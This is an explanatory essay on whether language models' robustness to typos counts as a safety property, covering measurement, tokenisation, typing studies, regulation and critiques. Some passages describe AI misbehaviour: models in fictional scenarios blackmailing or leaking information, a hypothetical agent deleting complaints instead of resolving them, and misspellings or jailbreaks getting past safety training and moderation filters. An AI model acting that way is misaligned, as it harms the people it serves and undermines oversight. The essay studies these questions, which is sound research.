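# Is robustness to typos a safety property of language models?

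## What typos are and how their effect on language models is measured

Typo robustness is how well a language model maintains the quality of its answers when the text it receives contains typing errors. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to predict text from very large collections of writing. People use them by typing a request, called a prompt. Models answer somewhat worse when a prompt contains typos, even ones a human reader would hardly notice. Researchers disagree about whether this is a safety problem or a shallow defect that shrinks as models improve.

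A typo is an unintended spelling error. "Misspelling" is a broader term that also includes errors by writers who do not know how to spell a word.

### Slips, random noise and deliberate misspellings

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts typos into four kinds, following older studies of typing.

| Kind | What goes wrong | "tablet" becomes |
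|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The finger hits a neighbouring key | tabket |
| Insertion | The finger catches a second key as well | tablket |
| Deletion | The finger misses a key | tabet |
| Transposition | Two keystrokes arrive in the wrong order | tabelt |

Some typos produce another real word, such as "form" for "from", and a spelling checker that looks at words one at a time will miss them.

People make errors in patterns, such as confusing adjacent keys or words that sound alike. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, drew French errors from Wikipedia's edit history, where most of the corrections concerned wrong accents, homophones and verb forms. Random noise has no such patterns because a program picks a letter and changes it to any other. Readers can tell the two apart. When Zhao and colleagues showed people 15 English sentences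 with keyboard-based errors, the average participant judged 10 of them natural, compared with about 5 of 15 when the errors ignored the keyboard.

Researchers have tried several ways to approximate real typos. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) replaces words with entries from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collects typos that editors corrected in Wikipedia page revisions, including 9,370 in English. *How Important is \`Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) uses one generator for errors typical of weak spellers and another for phonetic misspellings, with uniformly random errors as a control.

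Deliberate misspellings are not typos by the definition above, though arguments about typos often cite results about them. A spammer who writes "fr3e" wants a person to read the word and a filter to miss it. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field by Sperduti and Moreo (2025), therefore separates intentional from unintentional misspellings. An attacker can also try many spellings and keep the one that does the most damage, which people who mistype by accident don't do.

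### Why one wrong letter matters to a model

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are whole common words or pieces of rarer ones, from a list the developers fixed beforehand. The model learns a string of numbers for each token and works with those instead of individual letters. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) points out that even a minor misspelling can drastically change how a text is split.

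A tokeniser may well have the whole word "tablet" on its list. It is much less likely to have "tabelt", so it has to build that from pieces, such as "tab", "el" and "t". (This split is illustrative, and the real pieces depend on the tokeniser, which differs between model families.) Where a person sees a familiar word with two letters swapped, the model receives three tokens instead of one, in a sequence that was probably rare in its training text. This splitting of a misspelt word into more and rarer tokens is called fragmentation.

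Typos add little to a prompt's length. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one letter in every tenth word of a set of school mathematics problems, and the prompts grew from 59 tokens to 62. According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos, because one changed character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar parts, while those that use smaller pieces split the text more consistently.

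A typo changes both a word's spelling and how it is split into tokens. Researchers can change the split alone by giving a model a correctly spelt word in unusual tokens. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compares such splits with typos, the baseline that changes the text itself.

### From a benchmark to a score

In nearly every typo test, a researcher first runs the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. These unaltered questions are the clean input. A program then adds errors to a copy of the questions, the model answers again, and the researcher compares the scores. Zhu and colleagues, for example, drew 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, changed one random character in 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words, and repeated the procedure three times with different random choices.

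The comparison is only fair if the altered question still has the same answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as meaning-preserving when the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. Test designers usually avoid altering the parts of the text where an error is most likely to change the answer. Brittlebench leaves equations unchanged, while Zhao and colleagues add no errors to numbers, including those written out as words, or to the instructions around the question.

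Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right on clean input and 76 with typos. Its score drops by 4 percentage points, which is a relative drop of 5% from the clean score. Papers report both measures, and "a 5% drop" without further explanation can mean either.

Both figures can also hide many changes in individual answers. If 10 questions go from right to wrong and 6 go from wrong to right, the score falls by only 4, even though the result changed on 16 questions. A flip is an item on which the model's answer or decision differs between the clean and the altered version. This includes a change from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. Flips are what matter to someone who gets a single decision from the model, because improvements in other people's results don't help a person whose answer went wrong.

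Romanou and colleagues turn this idea into a single number. Score each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and call it Y. Its variance, a measure of spread, splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others. V_prompt is the average variance within a question across its different versions. Brittleness is V_prompt's share of the total variance. In the example above, 70 questions came out right both times, 14 wrong both times and 16 changed. The total variance is 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.172. Each changed question has an internal variance of 0.25, so V_prompt is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04, and brittleness is about 23%. That figure is fairly alarming for a model that lost 4 points, but both figures correctly describe the same results.

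Some of those flips may be due to chance rather than typos, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness and can give different answers to the same clean question. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they say they cannot separate chance from the effect of the wording, and they treat their figure as an upper bound. Zhu and colleagues reduce the problem by making the model always pick its most probable next token. Running the clean questions twice would give a direct estimate of how many answers flip without typos.

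Grading errors can also distort the results. The blog post *Adding Typos Made Haiku’s Accuracy Go Up* describes an experiment in which Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, improved by 22% on a programming benchmark as typos increased. The gain came from the grading program, which checked only the last block of code in each answer. With more typos, Haiku switched from writing several blocks to writing one about a fifth of the time, so the program checked the right code more often. When the experimenters graded every block, the gain disappeared.

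### Typo rates and their units

"A typo rate of 10%" has at least four meanings in this literature.

| Source | What the rate counts | Rates |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Share of words with one changed character | 5% to 30% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Number of typos divided by number of words | 10% to 70% |
| Romanou and colleagues | Chance that any given word receives an error | 50% by default |
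| *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* | Chance that any given token receives an error | Varied |
| *Adding Typos Made Haiku’s Accuracy Go Up* | Share of characters, judging by its sample sentences | 0.5% to 16% |

The difference between character and word error rates causes the most confusion. If 3% of characters are wrong and the errors are independent, the probability that a five-letter word contains no errors is 0.97^5, or about 86%, so roughly 14% of five-letter words contain at least one. If 16% of characters are wrong, that figure rises to 58%. The Haiku experiment, with errors in 16% of characters, is therefore a harsher test than that of Zhao and colleagues, with errors in 40% of words. Readers need to check the unit before comparing published rates.

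The best measurements of how many errors people leave in their text come from two very large typing studies. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, had 168,960 volunteers copy fifteen English sentences on physical keyboards. The volunteers used about 6% of their keypresses to delete text and left an average character error rate of 1.17%. Nine in ten left less than 2.66%. Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, repeated the exercise with 37,370 people on phones and found an average error rate of 2.34%, twice as high. More than half of the phone errors were replacements, a third were missing letters and the rest were extra letters. Transpositions are not a separate category because the measure counts single-character edits and a swap takes two.

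By the same calculation, these averages imply errors in about 6% of five-letter words typed on a keyboard and 11% on a phone. A test that changes one word in ten is therefore close to ordinary phone typing. Tests that change 30% or 50% of words are stress tests, and their results have little bearing on the average user.

The conversion is rough because real errors cluster. The volunteers were also mostly young visitors to a typing-test website, who were copying a sentence and trying to do well. Typos might be more common in a worried question written late at night and less common in a careful work request. The Haiku post gives a human typo rate of about 3%, higher than both measured averages, but cites no source.

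*PromptSet* (2024) gives a rougher estimate for prompts themselves, based on a dataset of prompts written by programmers. A spelling checker flagged nearly 17,000 words after some filtering. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these by hand and judged 33% to 40% to be real errors. Extrapolating from that sample gives a typo in about one prompt in eight. This rate is per prompt, unlike the earlier figures, and prompts in finished programs have presumably been proofread more than chat messages.

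### Research before large language models

Computer scientists have worked on correcting spelling since the 1960s. The effect of uncorrected errors on neural networks became a prominent question when Belinkov and Bisk tested machine translation systems. They inserted a recorded human error wherever they had one for a word, which changed about 40% of the words in their German test set. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Nematus, a widely used system at the time, fell from 34.2 to 10.7. With one neighbouring-key error in every word it fell to 0.6, but this doesn't show that human errors are less harmful, because the keyboard errors affected far more words. Google Translate fell from 38.7 to 18.6 on the German text with human errors, and correcting the text with Google's own spelling checker raised the score only to 25.0. On Czech, the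 checker made the results slightly worse.

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton tested the worst case instead. They trained BERT, an early Google language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. For each review, their program tried every permitted single-letter edit until one changed the label. They allowed edits only inside longer words, so that people could still read the text. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%.

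*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a set of tests modelled on how software engineers look for bugs. One test swaps two neighbouring letters and counts how often the model's verdict changes. It needs no correct answers, so it works on any text. Across three commercial systems and two research models, the swap changed between 3.8% and 10.4% of verdicts on the sentiment of airline tweets. The two research models changed 12.0% and 18.2% of their verdicts on whether two questions were duplicates. CheckList also found much worse weaknesses than typos, with several of the same systems failing nearly every case in some of the tests on negation.

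Both of these last studies tested BERT models trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. A randomly placed swap changed 5.2% of the model's verdicts, while a single edit chosen by an adversary lowered its accuracy by 44.5 points. The texts differed, and the adversary had more kinds of edit available, but most of that gap surely comes from whether the letter is chosen at random or by an adversary. Worst-case figures like the second are therefore good evidence of what an attacker can do, but poor evidence of how ordinary typos affect a model.

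### Two readings of "safety property"

Whether robustness to typos concerns safety depends on how "safety" is defined. Reliability is how consistently a system gives the right result in ordinary use. Security is how well it withstands someone trying to make it fail. Safety is whether its behaviour, faulty or not, harms people. A model that garbles a recipe because of a typo is unreliable but does little harm. The categories overlap, however. Sperduti and Moreo call systems that cope with misspellings "safer" partly because deliberate misspellings can get hate speech past a moderation filter, which is a security failure that leads to harm.

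"Safety property" also has an older, formal meaning in computer science: a statement that a program never does some specified bad thing, such as a signalling system letting two trains onto the same stretch of track. A single run that ends in the bad state disproves it. "No single typo ever changes this model's advice to call an ambulance" would be a safety property in this sense, and a benchmark that samples a few thousand prompts could disprove it but never prove it. People who argue about typos and language models rarely use the term this strictly.

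People who call typo robustness a safety property tend to use the term loosely, in one of two ways. The more direct meaning is that failures under typos themselves cause harm, as when a patient mistypes a symptom and gets the wrong advice. Evidence for this has to show that typos, at the rates people really make them, change decisions that matter. An average drop in scores on school mathematics problems is weak support.

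On the diagnostic reading, typos matter mainly because a model's typo score predicts other, more serious failures. A model that makes mistakes because of an irrelevant letter may have learned patterns that hold only for inputs like its training data, a fault known as brittle generalisation, and the same fault could surface later when much more is at stake. To support this reading, researchers would have to compare many models and find that those with poor typo scores also fail in these other ways more than their general ability would predict. The two readings can lead to different conclusions about the same system. A spelling corrector placed in front of a medical chatbot might remove most of the direct harm but leave the underlying model as brittle as before.

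## The case for treating typo robustness as a safety property

Several papers each argue for part of the case that typo robustness is a safety property. Separate arguments support the direct and diagnostic readings. Researchers also point out that safety tests mostly use clean text and that typos are easy to add, which are reasons to test for typos in particular.

### Everyday errors and serious advice

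The direct argument has four premises:

1. People make typing errors in ordinary use.
2. They ask language models about health, law and other matters where a wrong answer can hurt them.
3. Typos at ordinary rates sometimes change those answers for the worse.
4. A system whose advice on such matters changes with a slip of the finger is unsafe for that use.

The typing studies described above leave little doubt that people make errors, and there is little dispute about the kinds of questions they ask language models. *Can Typos Cause Harm?* (Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the growing use of these models in healthcare and education.

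The argument therefore depends on how often typos make answers worse, an empirical question that a small drop in a model's average score doesn't settle. Suppose, using invented figures, that people ask a model a million medical questions a day, half of the questions contain a typo, and the typo turns sound advice into harmful advice in one of every thousand of those. Typos would then make 500 answers a day harmful. If no answers improved, the model's score would fall by 0.05 percentage points, which most benchmarks could not detect.

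Whether such a system counts as unsafe is a matter of judgement. Typos might add few errors to those the model already makes on clean input, which would reassure someone who cares only about total harm. Someone who cares about predictability would still object to the change in behaviour, because a hospital that had tested the system on neatly typed questions could no longer rely on those test results.

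Zhao and colleagues accept much of this argument without using the word "safety". They write that typo robustness is "not just a usability concern" and give reliable behaviour, user trust and consistent performance as their reasons. That is a claim about reliability, as defined earlier. Sperduti and Moreo do discuss safety, but mainly because of deliberate misspellings. They describe a 2021 test of hate speech detectors in which every system struggled with altered spellings, although Google's Perspective did much better than the others. An accidental typo in an abusive post could also get it past a filter.

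### Typos as a sign of reliance on surface form

The diagnostic argument starts from the fact that a typo usually leaves the right answer unchanged: the "captial" of France is still Paris. Sperduti and Moreo cite psychological research showing that people read misspelt text with little effort, sometimes without noticing the errors. A model that gives a different answer because of a typo has responded to the question's spelling and not only to its meaning. According to the argument, such a model may also fail when its input changes in ways that are much harder to test, such as when it describes a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses.

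Researchers call a difference between a model's training data and what it meets in use a distribution shift, and they call inputs far from the training data out-of-distribution. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) set out the theory that links typos to more serious shifts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In their simplest example, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position.

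They also describe a more worrying case, in which a system detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Testing it on scans from the same hospitals could not have exposed the problem, because the shortcut worked there.

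Geirhos and colleagues make an argument close to the diagnostic one about adversarial attacks, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail. They suggest that if an attack changes a model's prediction without changing the meaning of the input, something like shortcut learning may be occurring. Their claim is cautious, and it concerns changes chosen to make the model fail, not random typos.

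They also give three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test, and typos meet them unevenly.

- **There must be a clear distribution shift.** This is doubtful for typos, because text from the web contains so many of them. Zhao and colleagues found that models cope better with realistic typos than with random ones, and suspect that the models had met similar errors in training.
- **The test must have a well-defined intended solution.** Typos do well here, since the original answer still applies.
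- **Most current models must struggle with it.** Only measurements on current models can show whether they do.

The typo case also differs from the X-ray case, where the system relied on the wrong feature. A language model that fails on "captial" may be relying on the right feature, the word itself, but not recognising it. It is less obvious why that failure should predict failures on correctly spelt questions about unfamiliar things.

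Two groups argue that typo robustness is linked to safety. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that models' internal separation of true from false statements weakens as typos and other changes make the statements less like training text. They conclude that language models rely on brittle surface features. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) connect typos to safety more directly. They treat typos and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training, as forms of the same distribution shift, because typos and successful jailbreaks both activate unusually many of a model's internal features. But they studied jailbreaks in only one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so their results can't show whether models with poor typo scores are also easier to jailbreak, as the diagnostic reading requires.

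The diagnostic argument has two empirical premises. The first is that the typo, not chance, caused the change. The second is that whatever causes failures under typos also causes failures under more serious shifts. The second is much harder to establish, and the argument is weak without it.

### Clean text in safety training and tests

The coverage argument is that developers train and test models on neater text than users write. According to Zhao and colleagues, most evaluations assume error-free input and so often overestimate how well models do in practice. Zinjad and colleagues say safety research has concentrated on deliberate attacks and paid less attention to harmless but imperfect input. If they are right, a model could pass every standard safety test without its developers learning how it handles misspelt requests.

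The same gap could affect training. Models first learn from large amounts of text, and then developers teach them to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, a stage known as post-training. Suresh and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks may work because the first stage teaches models to understand such prompts, while the safety part of post-training covers them poorly. Typos might work the same way. A model that has read millions of misspelt web pages can understand a misspelt request for something dangerous, but it might fail to refuse if it learned to refuse only from correctly spelt examples. Zhao and colleagues suspect that current post-training methods more generally favour clean prompts and may leave models underprepared for noisy ones.

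Researchers could check whether safety data are clean by running a spelling checker over the main training sets and benchmarks and looking at a sample of the flagged words by hand. To find out whether behaviour learned on clean text carries over to text with typos, they have to repeat safety tests with typos, as Zinjad and colleagues did with harmful requests. Their results were mixed, and small changes to a request could also turn an unsafe response into a refusal.

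The coverage argument is modest and probably the easiest of the four to accept. It gives developers a reason to include typos in safety tests even if the results turn out to be reassuring, because they can't know the results in advance.

### The low cost of the test

Many tests of unfamiliar situations take a lot of work. Testing how a model handles rare diseases, for example, requires someone to collect cases and doctors to agree on the right answers. Even rewording existing questions is hard. Haller and colleagues would have preferred natural rewordings to some of their artificial changes, but they say it is difficult to automate paraphrases that keep the meaning and still move the text far enough from the training data.

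A program can add typos to an existing benchmark, and the original answer key still applies. Zhao and colleagues did this in 12 languages. They needed people only to judge whether the typos looked natural. They recruited at least 15 participants per language and paid most of them about £1 for each completed set of judgements. Adding another language mainly requires specifying its keyboard layout and typing conventions.

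The saving is smaller than it first appears. The tests by Zhu and colleagues, for example, needed 48,000 answers from each model on top of the clean run. Sperduti and Moreo think the high cost of experiments with large language models is a likely reason researchers have recently produced few new methods for dealing with misspellings. Grading is also easy only when the answer is a number, a multiple-choice option or something else a program can check. If a model gives two differently worded pieces of medical advice, someone has to decide whether they mean the same thing.

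More importantly, a cheap test isn't necessarily informative. Doctors take patients' temperatures not only because it is cheap but also because fever often accompanies infection. The cost argument therefore depends on the diagnostic argument, specifically on evidence that typo scores correlate with the failures that are expensive to measure.

### Robustness in the safety literature

Safety researchers have treated robustness as part of their subject for at least a decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues on how AI systems might cause accidents, included the problem of keeping a system robust in circumstances unlike those of its training, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) recounts. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), divided the field into four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment (building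 models that pursue human values) and systemic safety, which covers wider risks such as cyberattacks.

Robustness is a safety property, but it doesn't follow that typo robustness is one. Hendrycks and colleagues want models that withstand adversaries, unusual situations and "Black Swan" events, which are rare and have extreme consequences. One of their examples is the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading systems wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. They also recommend benchmarks that test "wild" distribution shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, over those that test "mild" ones. Ordinary typos are common and, at least to a human reader, mild, so they would rank fairly low among these priorities.

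Another part of the same paper supports typo tests better. To make models more honest, Hendrycks and colleagues propose testing them for inconsistency, reasoning that a model that contradicts itself can't be asserting only what it believes. A model that answers a question differently depending on how the user spelt it is inconsistent in roughly this sense. But it might just have misread the question, so a typo test would be weak evidence of dishonesty.

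### What laws and standards require

The closest thing to a legal duty to handle typos is in the European Union's AI Act, which *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) describes as a framework based on product safety. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems" (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article doesn't mention typos, but it seems to cover them, because a mistyped question is an error that arises when a person interacts with a system. Misspellings meant to fool a system fit better under a separate paragraph on attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit its vulnerabilities.

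It is unclear how much resilience the law requires. *Lost in Vagueness* finds that the Act's definition of robustness is not specific enough, and Article 15 leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis, reads the article as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the requirement into questions for developers, including whether they have tested the system against external errors and how the system detects such errors in use. A typo test would be an obvious way to answer the first question.

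No developer has to comply with Article 15 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of the first group, and medical devices as an example of the second. A general chatbot that someone asks about a rash does not obviously belong to either group, although the direct argument fully applies to it.

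The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) places robustness under validity and reliability and lists safety as a separate characteristic. However, it also says that a robust system should minimise harm to people in unexpected settings.

The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, lists typing errors among the robustness risks, which come from small disturbances that an application should handle without error under normal circumstances. It puts inputs that the system can't be expected to process properly in a separate category, where the aim is to detect them. By that standard, a medical chatbot should answer a question about a "tabelt" as if the user had spelt it correctly, and should recognise when a message is too garbled to answer.

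## The case that typo robustness is a shallow measure

No one appears to have published a full argument that typo robustness, specifically, is not a safety property, so critics have to build the case from general arguments about what benchmarks measure and what makes an AI system dangerous. The closest published argument is about prompt wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and concluded that much of the models' apparent sensitivity came from the grading, which often rejected correct answers because they used different words. This result may not carry over to typos, although the Haiku experiment described earlier had a similar grading fault.

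### Capability under another name

Typos usually hurt larger models less. At a typo rate of 10%, Zhao and colleagues measured an average relative drop in performance of 9.9% for the small models in Google's Gemma family and 3.7% for the large ones. Romanou and colleagues dispute that making models larger will solve the problem. But if it does, a developer who advertises better typo robustness as safety work will be taking credit for an improvement that ordinary progress would have brought anyway.

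Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use their title word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They propose a test to find the safety benchmarks that make this easy:

1. Run many models on ordinary capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1.
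2. Find the weighting of the benchmarks that spreads the models furthest apart, which statisticians call the first principal component, or PC₁. The capability score of model *i* is its weighted total, (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This one number captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models.
3. Rank the models by capability score, rank them again by the safety benchmark, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A value of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order.

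For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low. Their results for robustness to hostile text split into two groups.

| Benchmark | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, swapped words, paraphrases and other changes | 65.5% |
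| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word-level changes | 45.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreak text that an algorithm searches for | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreak prompts collected from real use | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model writes and refines | −42.8% |

AdvGLUE is the closest benchmark to a typo test, and its scores correlate with capability about as strongly as one capability benchmark's scores do with another's. The unaltered questions already had a 61.7% correlation with capability, so altering them barely changed what the benchmark measured.

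This evidence is suggestive but has two weaknesses. AdvGLUE mixes typos with several other changes chosen to defeat BERT and similar models, so they aren't ordinary slips. Ren and colleagues also appear to have used accuracy on the altered text, not the drop from clean text. Suppose one model scores 90 on clean questions and 84 with typos, while another scores 60 and 59. The first scores higher on altered text because it is better at the task, but the second is less sensitive to typos.

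Ren and colleagues show that the choice of measure can greatly change how strongly a calibration score correlates with accuracy. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure that mixes calibration with accuracy, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. Accuracy on misspelt text similarly mixes robustness to typos with general accuracy.

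*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) uses "effective robustness" to separate robustness from general capability. Models that score better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too, so the method fits a trend through the scores of ordinary models and measures how far a given model lies above it. For example, if models that score 80 on clean text typically score 74 with typos, a model that scores 80 and 78 has an effective robustness of 4 points. A typo benchmark that reported this figure would be much less open to the criticism that it measures capability again.

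Researchers might not keep using a measure that controls for general capability. Ren and colleagues point out that early research on corrupted inputs did control for it, but later work drifted back to measures that didn't.

More recent work supports the general worry but doesn't settle the question for typos. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, which is supposed to measure social bias. In one BBQ-style question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may say "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Similarly, a model may get a misspelt mathematics problem wrong because of the typos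 or because it reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues covered seven safety concepts, none of which was robustness to noise. But they released their scores and suggest that designers of new benchmarks test the same models and compare results. Someone could do this by measuring how much typos lower each model's score, then checking whether those drops correlate with reasoning scores, with refusal of harmful requests, or with neither.

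Defenders of typo robustness have a good reply to the capability argument, which is that a property can improve as models become more capable and still cause harm when it is missing. Newer cars tend to have better brakes, but brakes still matter for safety. Someone who asks a small, cheap model about a drug dose gets no benefit from the robustness of a larger one. Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can measure a real safety property and still correlate with capability. Their advice is about where researchers should spend their time. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post accompanying their paper, summarizes it as "Focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale."

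The capability argument therefore makes research on typos a lower priority but does little to weaken the direct reading. It weakens the diagnostic reading more, because developers already know roughly how capable their models are, and a typo score that only reflects capability wouldn't reveal any new risks.

### A fault in the tokeniser

A typo changes the tokens a model receives. Critics can therefore argue that failing on misspelled text, like failing an exam because the questions were smudged in printing, reveals very little about what the model has learned. Zhu and colleagues do attribute the losses they measured mainly to fragmentation, the splitting of misspelled words into smaller tokens.

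If that explanation is right, a poor typo score should predict trouble with other text that the tokeniser splits into unusual pieces, such as rare surnames or the names of new drugs, but not the wider failures described by the diagnostic reading. A better tokeniser might remove the weakness without improving the model's judgement.

The comparison with the student is not quite fair, because although the developers fix the list of tokens, the model learns from its training data what to do with them, including the odd fragments that typos produce. When it can't recover a word from its fragments, that is partly a failure of learning. The argument also doesn't weaken the direct reading, because a patient who gets bad advice is no better off if the tokeniser is to blame.

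### A score that is easy to raise

Ren and colleagues quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Typo robustness seems especially vulnerable to this problem, because developers can raise a typo score in several ways without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

One way to make a model more robust to typos is to train it on misspelt text. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a study of how models process scrambled words, cites earlier work in which training on noisy data reduced the damage from noise. Another way is to correct the spelling first. The blog post *Active typo correction outperforms passive typo correction in GPT-3.5* (2024) tested this on an older OpenAI model, using common-sense questions with typos in key words. GPT-3.5 answered 88.8% of them correctly, and 92.0% when it first corrected each question and then answered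 the corrected version. The model was the same in both cases, so any wider tendency to generalise badly was presumably still there.

Even the grading program can change a model's score. *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up* reports that Haiku's score rose from 31% to 53% after a change in how the program extracted code from its answers. Such problems also affect other AI benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a European Commission review that lists gaming among the systemic problems of these benchmarks.

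A spelling corrector that prevents wrong medical advice helps users, so not all of this is gaming. The stronger objection is to using typo tests as a diagnostic. A patch for typos could hide a weakness that the test would otherwise have revealed, just as a drug that lowers a fever makes a thermometer less useful for detecting the infection.

Developers can raise a model's typo score without intending to cheat, because customers often make typos and a commercial product needs to cope with them. A low score might therefore be a useful warning, but a high one could mean either that the model generalises well or that its developers dealt with typos specifically. To tell which, an evaluator would need to know how the model was trained and what other software processes the prompt, which companies often don't disclose.

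### Dangerous models that read perfectly

A model can read its input correctly and still fail in the ways that most worry safety researchers. It might deceive the people who oversee it, or competently pursue a goal that nobody intended. Ren and colleagues quote a definition of the second problem, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not carry over as desired.

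Suppose a company tells an AI agent to "reduse the backlog of complaints". The agent understands the misspelt word but deletes the complaints instead of resolving them. It would pass any typo test, and understanding the typo makes it more effective at the wrong task. Conversely, an honest model with harmless goals could misunderstand many typos.

There is some evidence that greater general ability does not always bring better conduct. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined models' results on two knowledge tests into one score. Across 20 models, those with higher scores tended to do better at simulated retail tasks, with a correlation of +0.60. The study also put 21 models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Models with higher knowledge scores tended to behave worse in these scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between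 knowledge and avoiding such acts.

That negative relation may not be real. It weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the set to 40 models, and the data were too noisy to show whether it had changed. But neither figure is a reason to expect more knowledgeable models to behave better. If typo robustness mostly follows general ability, it is unlikely to help much in predicting whether a model will resort to blackmail.

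The jailbreak results from *Safetywashing* seem to support this more directly. Across the same kind of chat models, scores on AdvGLUE rise with capability while resistance to jailbreaks falls. It is tempting to conclude that models which cope better with altered text are easier to jailbreak, but the figures don't establish that. If two rankings have correlations *a* and *b* with a third, the correlation between them can lie anywhere in this range:

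ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With *a* = 0.655 for AdvGLUE, *b* = −0.314 for human jailbreaks, and the same models in both rankings, the correlation between the two scores could be anywhere from −0.92 to +0.51. Strong typo robustness could therefore go with either weak or fairly good resistance to jailbreaks, and only comparing the two scores model by model would show which.

Defenders can answer that typo robustness may be necessary for safety without being sufficient. Airlines test pilots' eyesight even though good eyesight alone doesn't make a pilot safe. Similarly, a medical chatbot that misreads symptoms because of typos is unsafe even if it is honest. Zinjad and colleagues also found that typos and paraphrases can change whether a model responds safely to a harmful request, which is a reason not to separate how a model reads from how it behaves too sharply.

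This reply works for harms that begin with a misreading, but not for deception or wrong goals, because typo robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding them. Using typo scores as a warning of those failures requires evidence that the scores correlate with them in practice, and the eyesight comparison provides none.

### Fair service and honest benchmarks

A possible intermediate view is that typo sensitivity matters for reasons other than safety, such as fairness. Phone users leave more errors than people at keyboards, and people with dyslexia or a weak command of the language probably leave more still. If a model's answers get worse with each error, these users get worse service for the same price.

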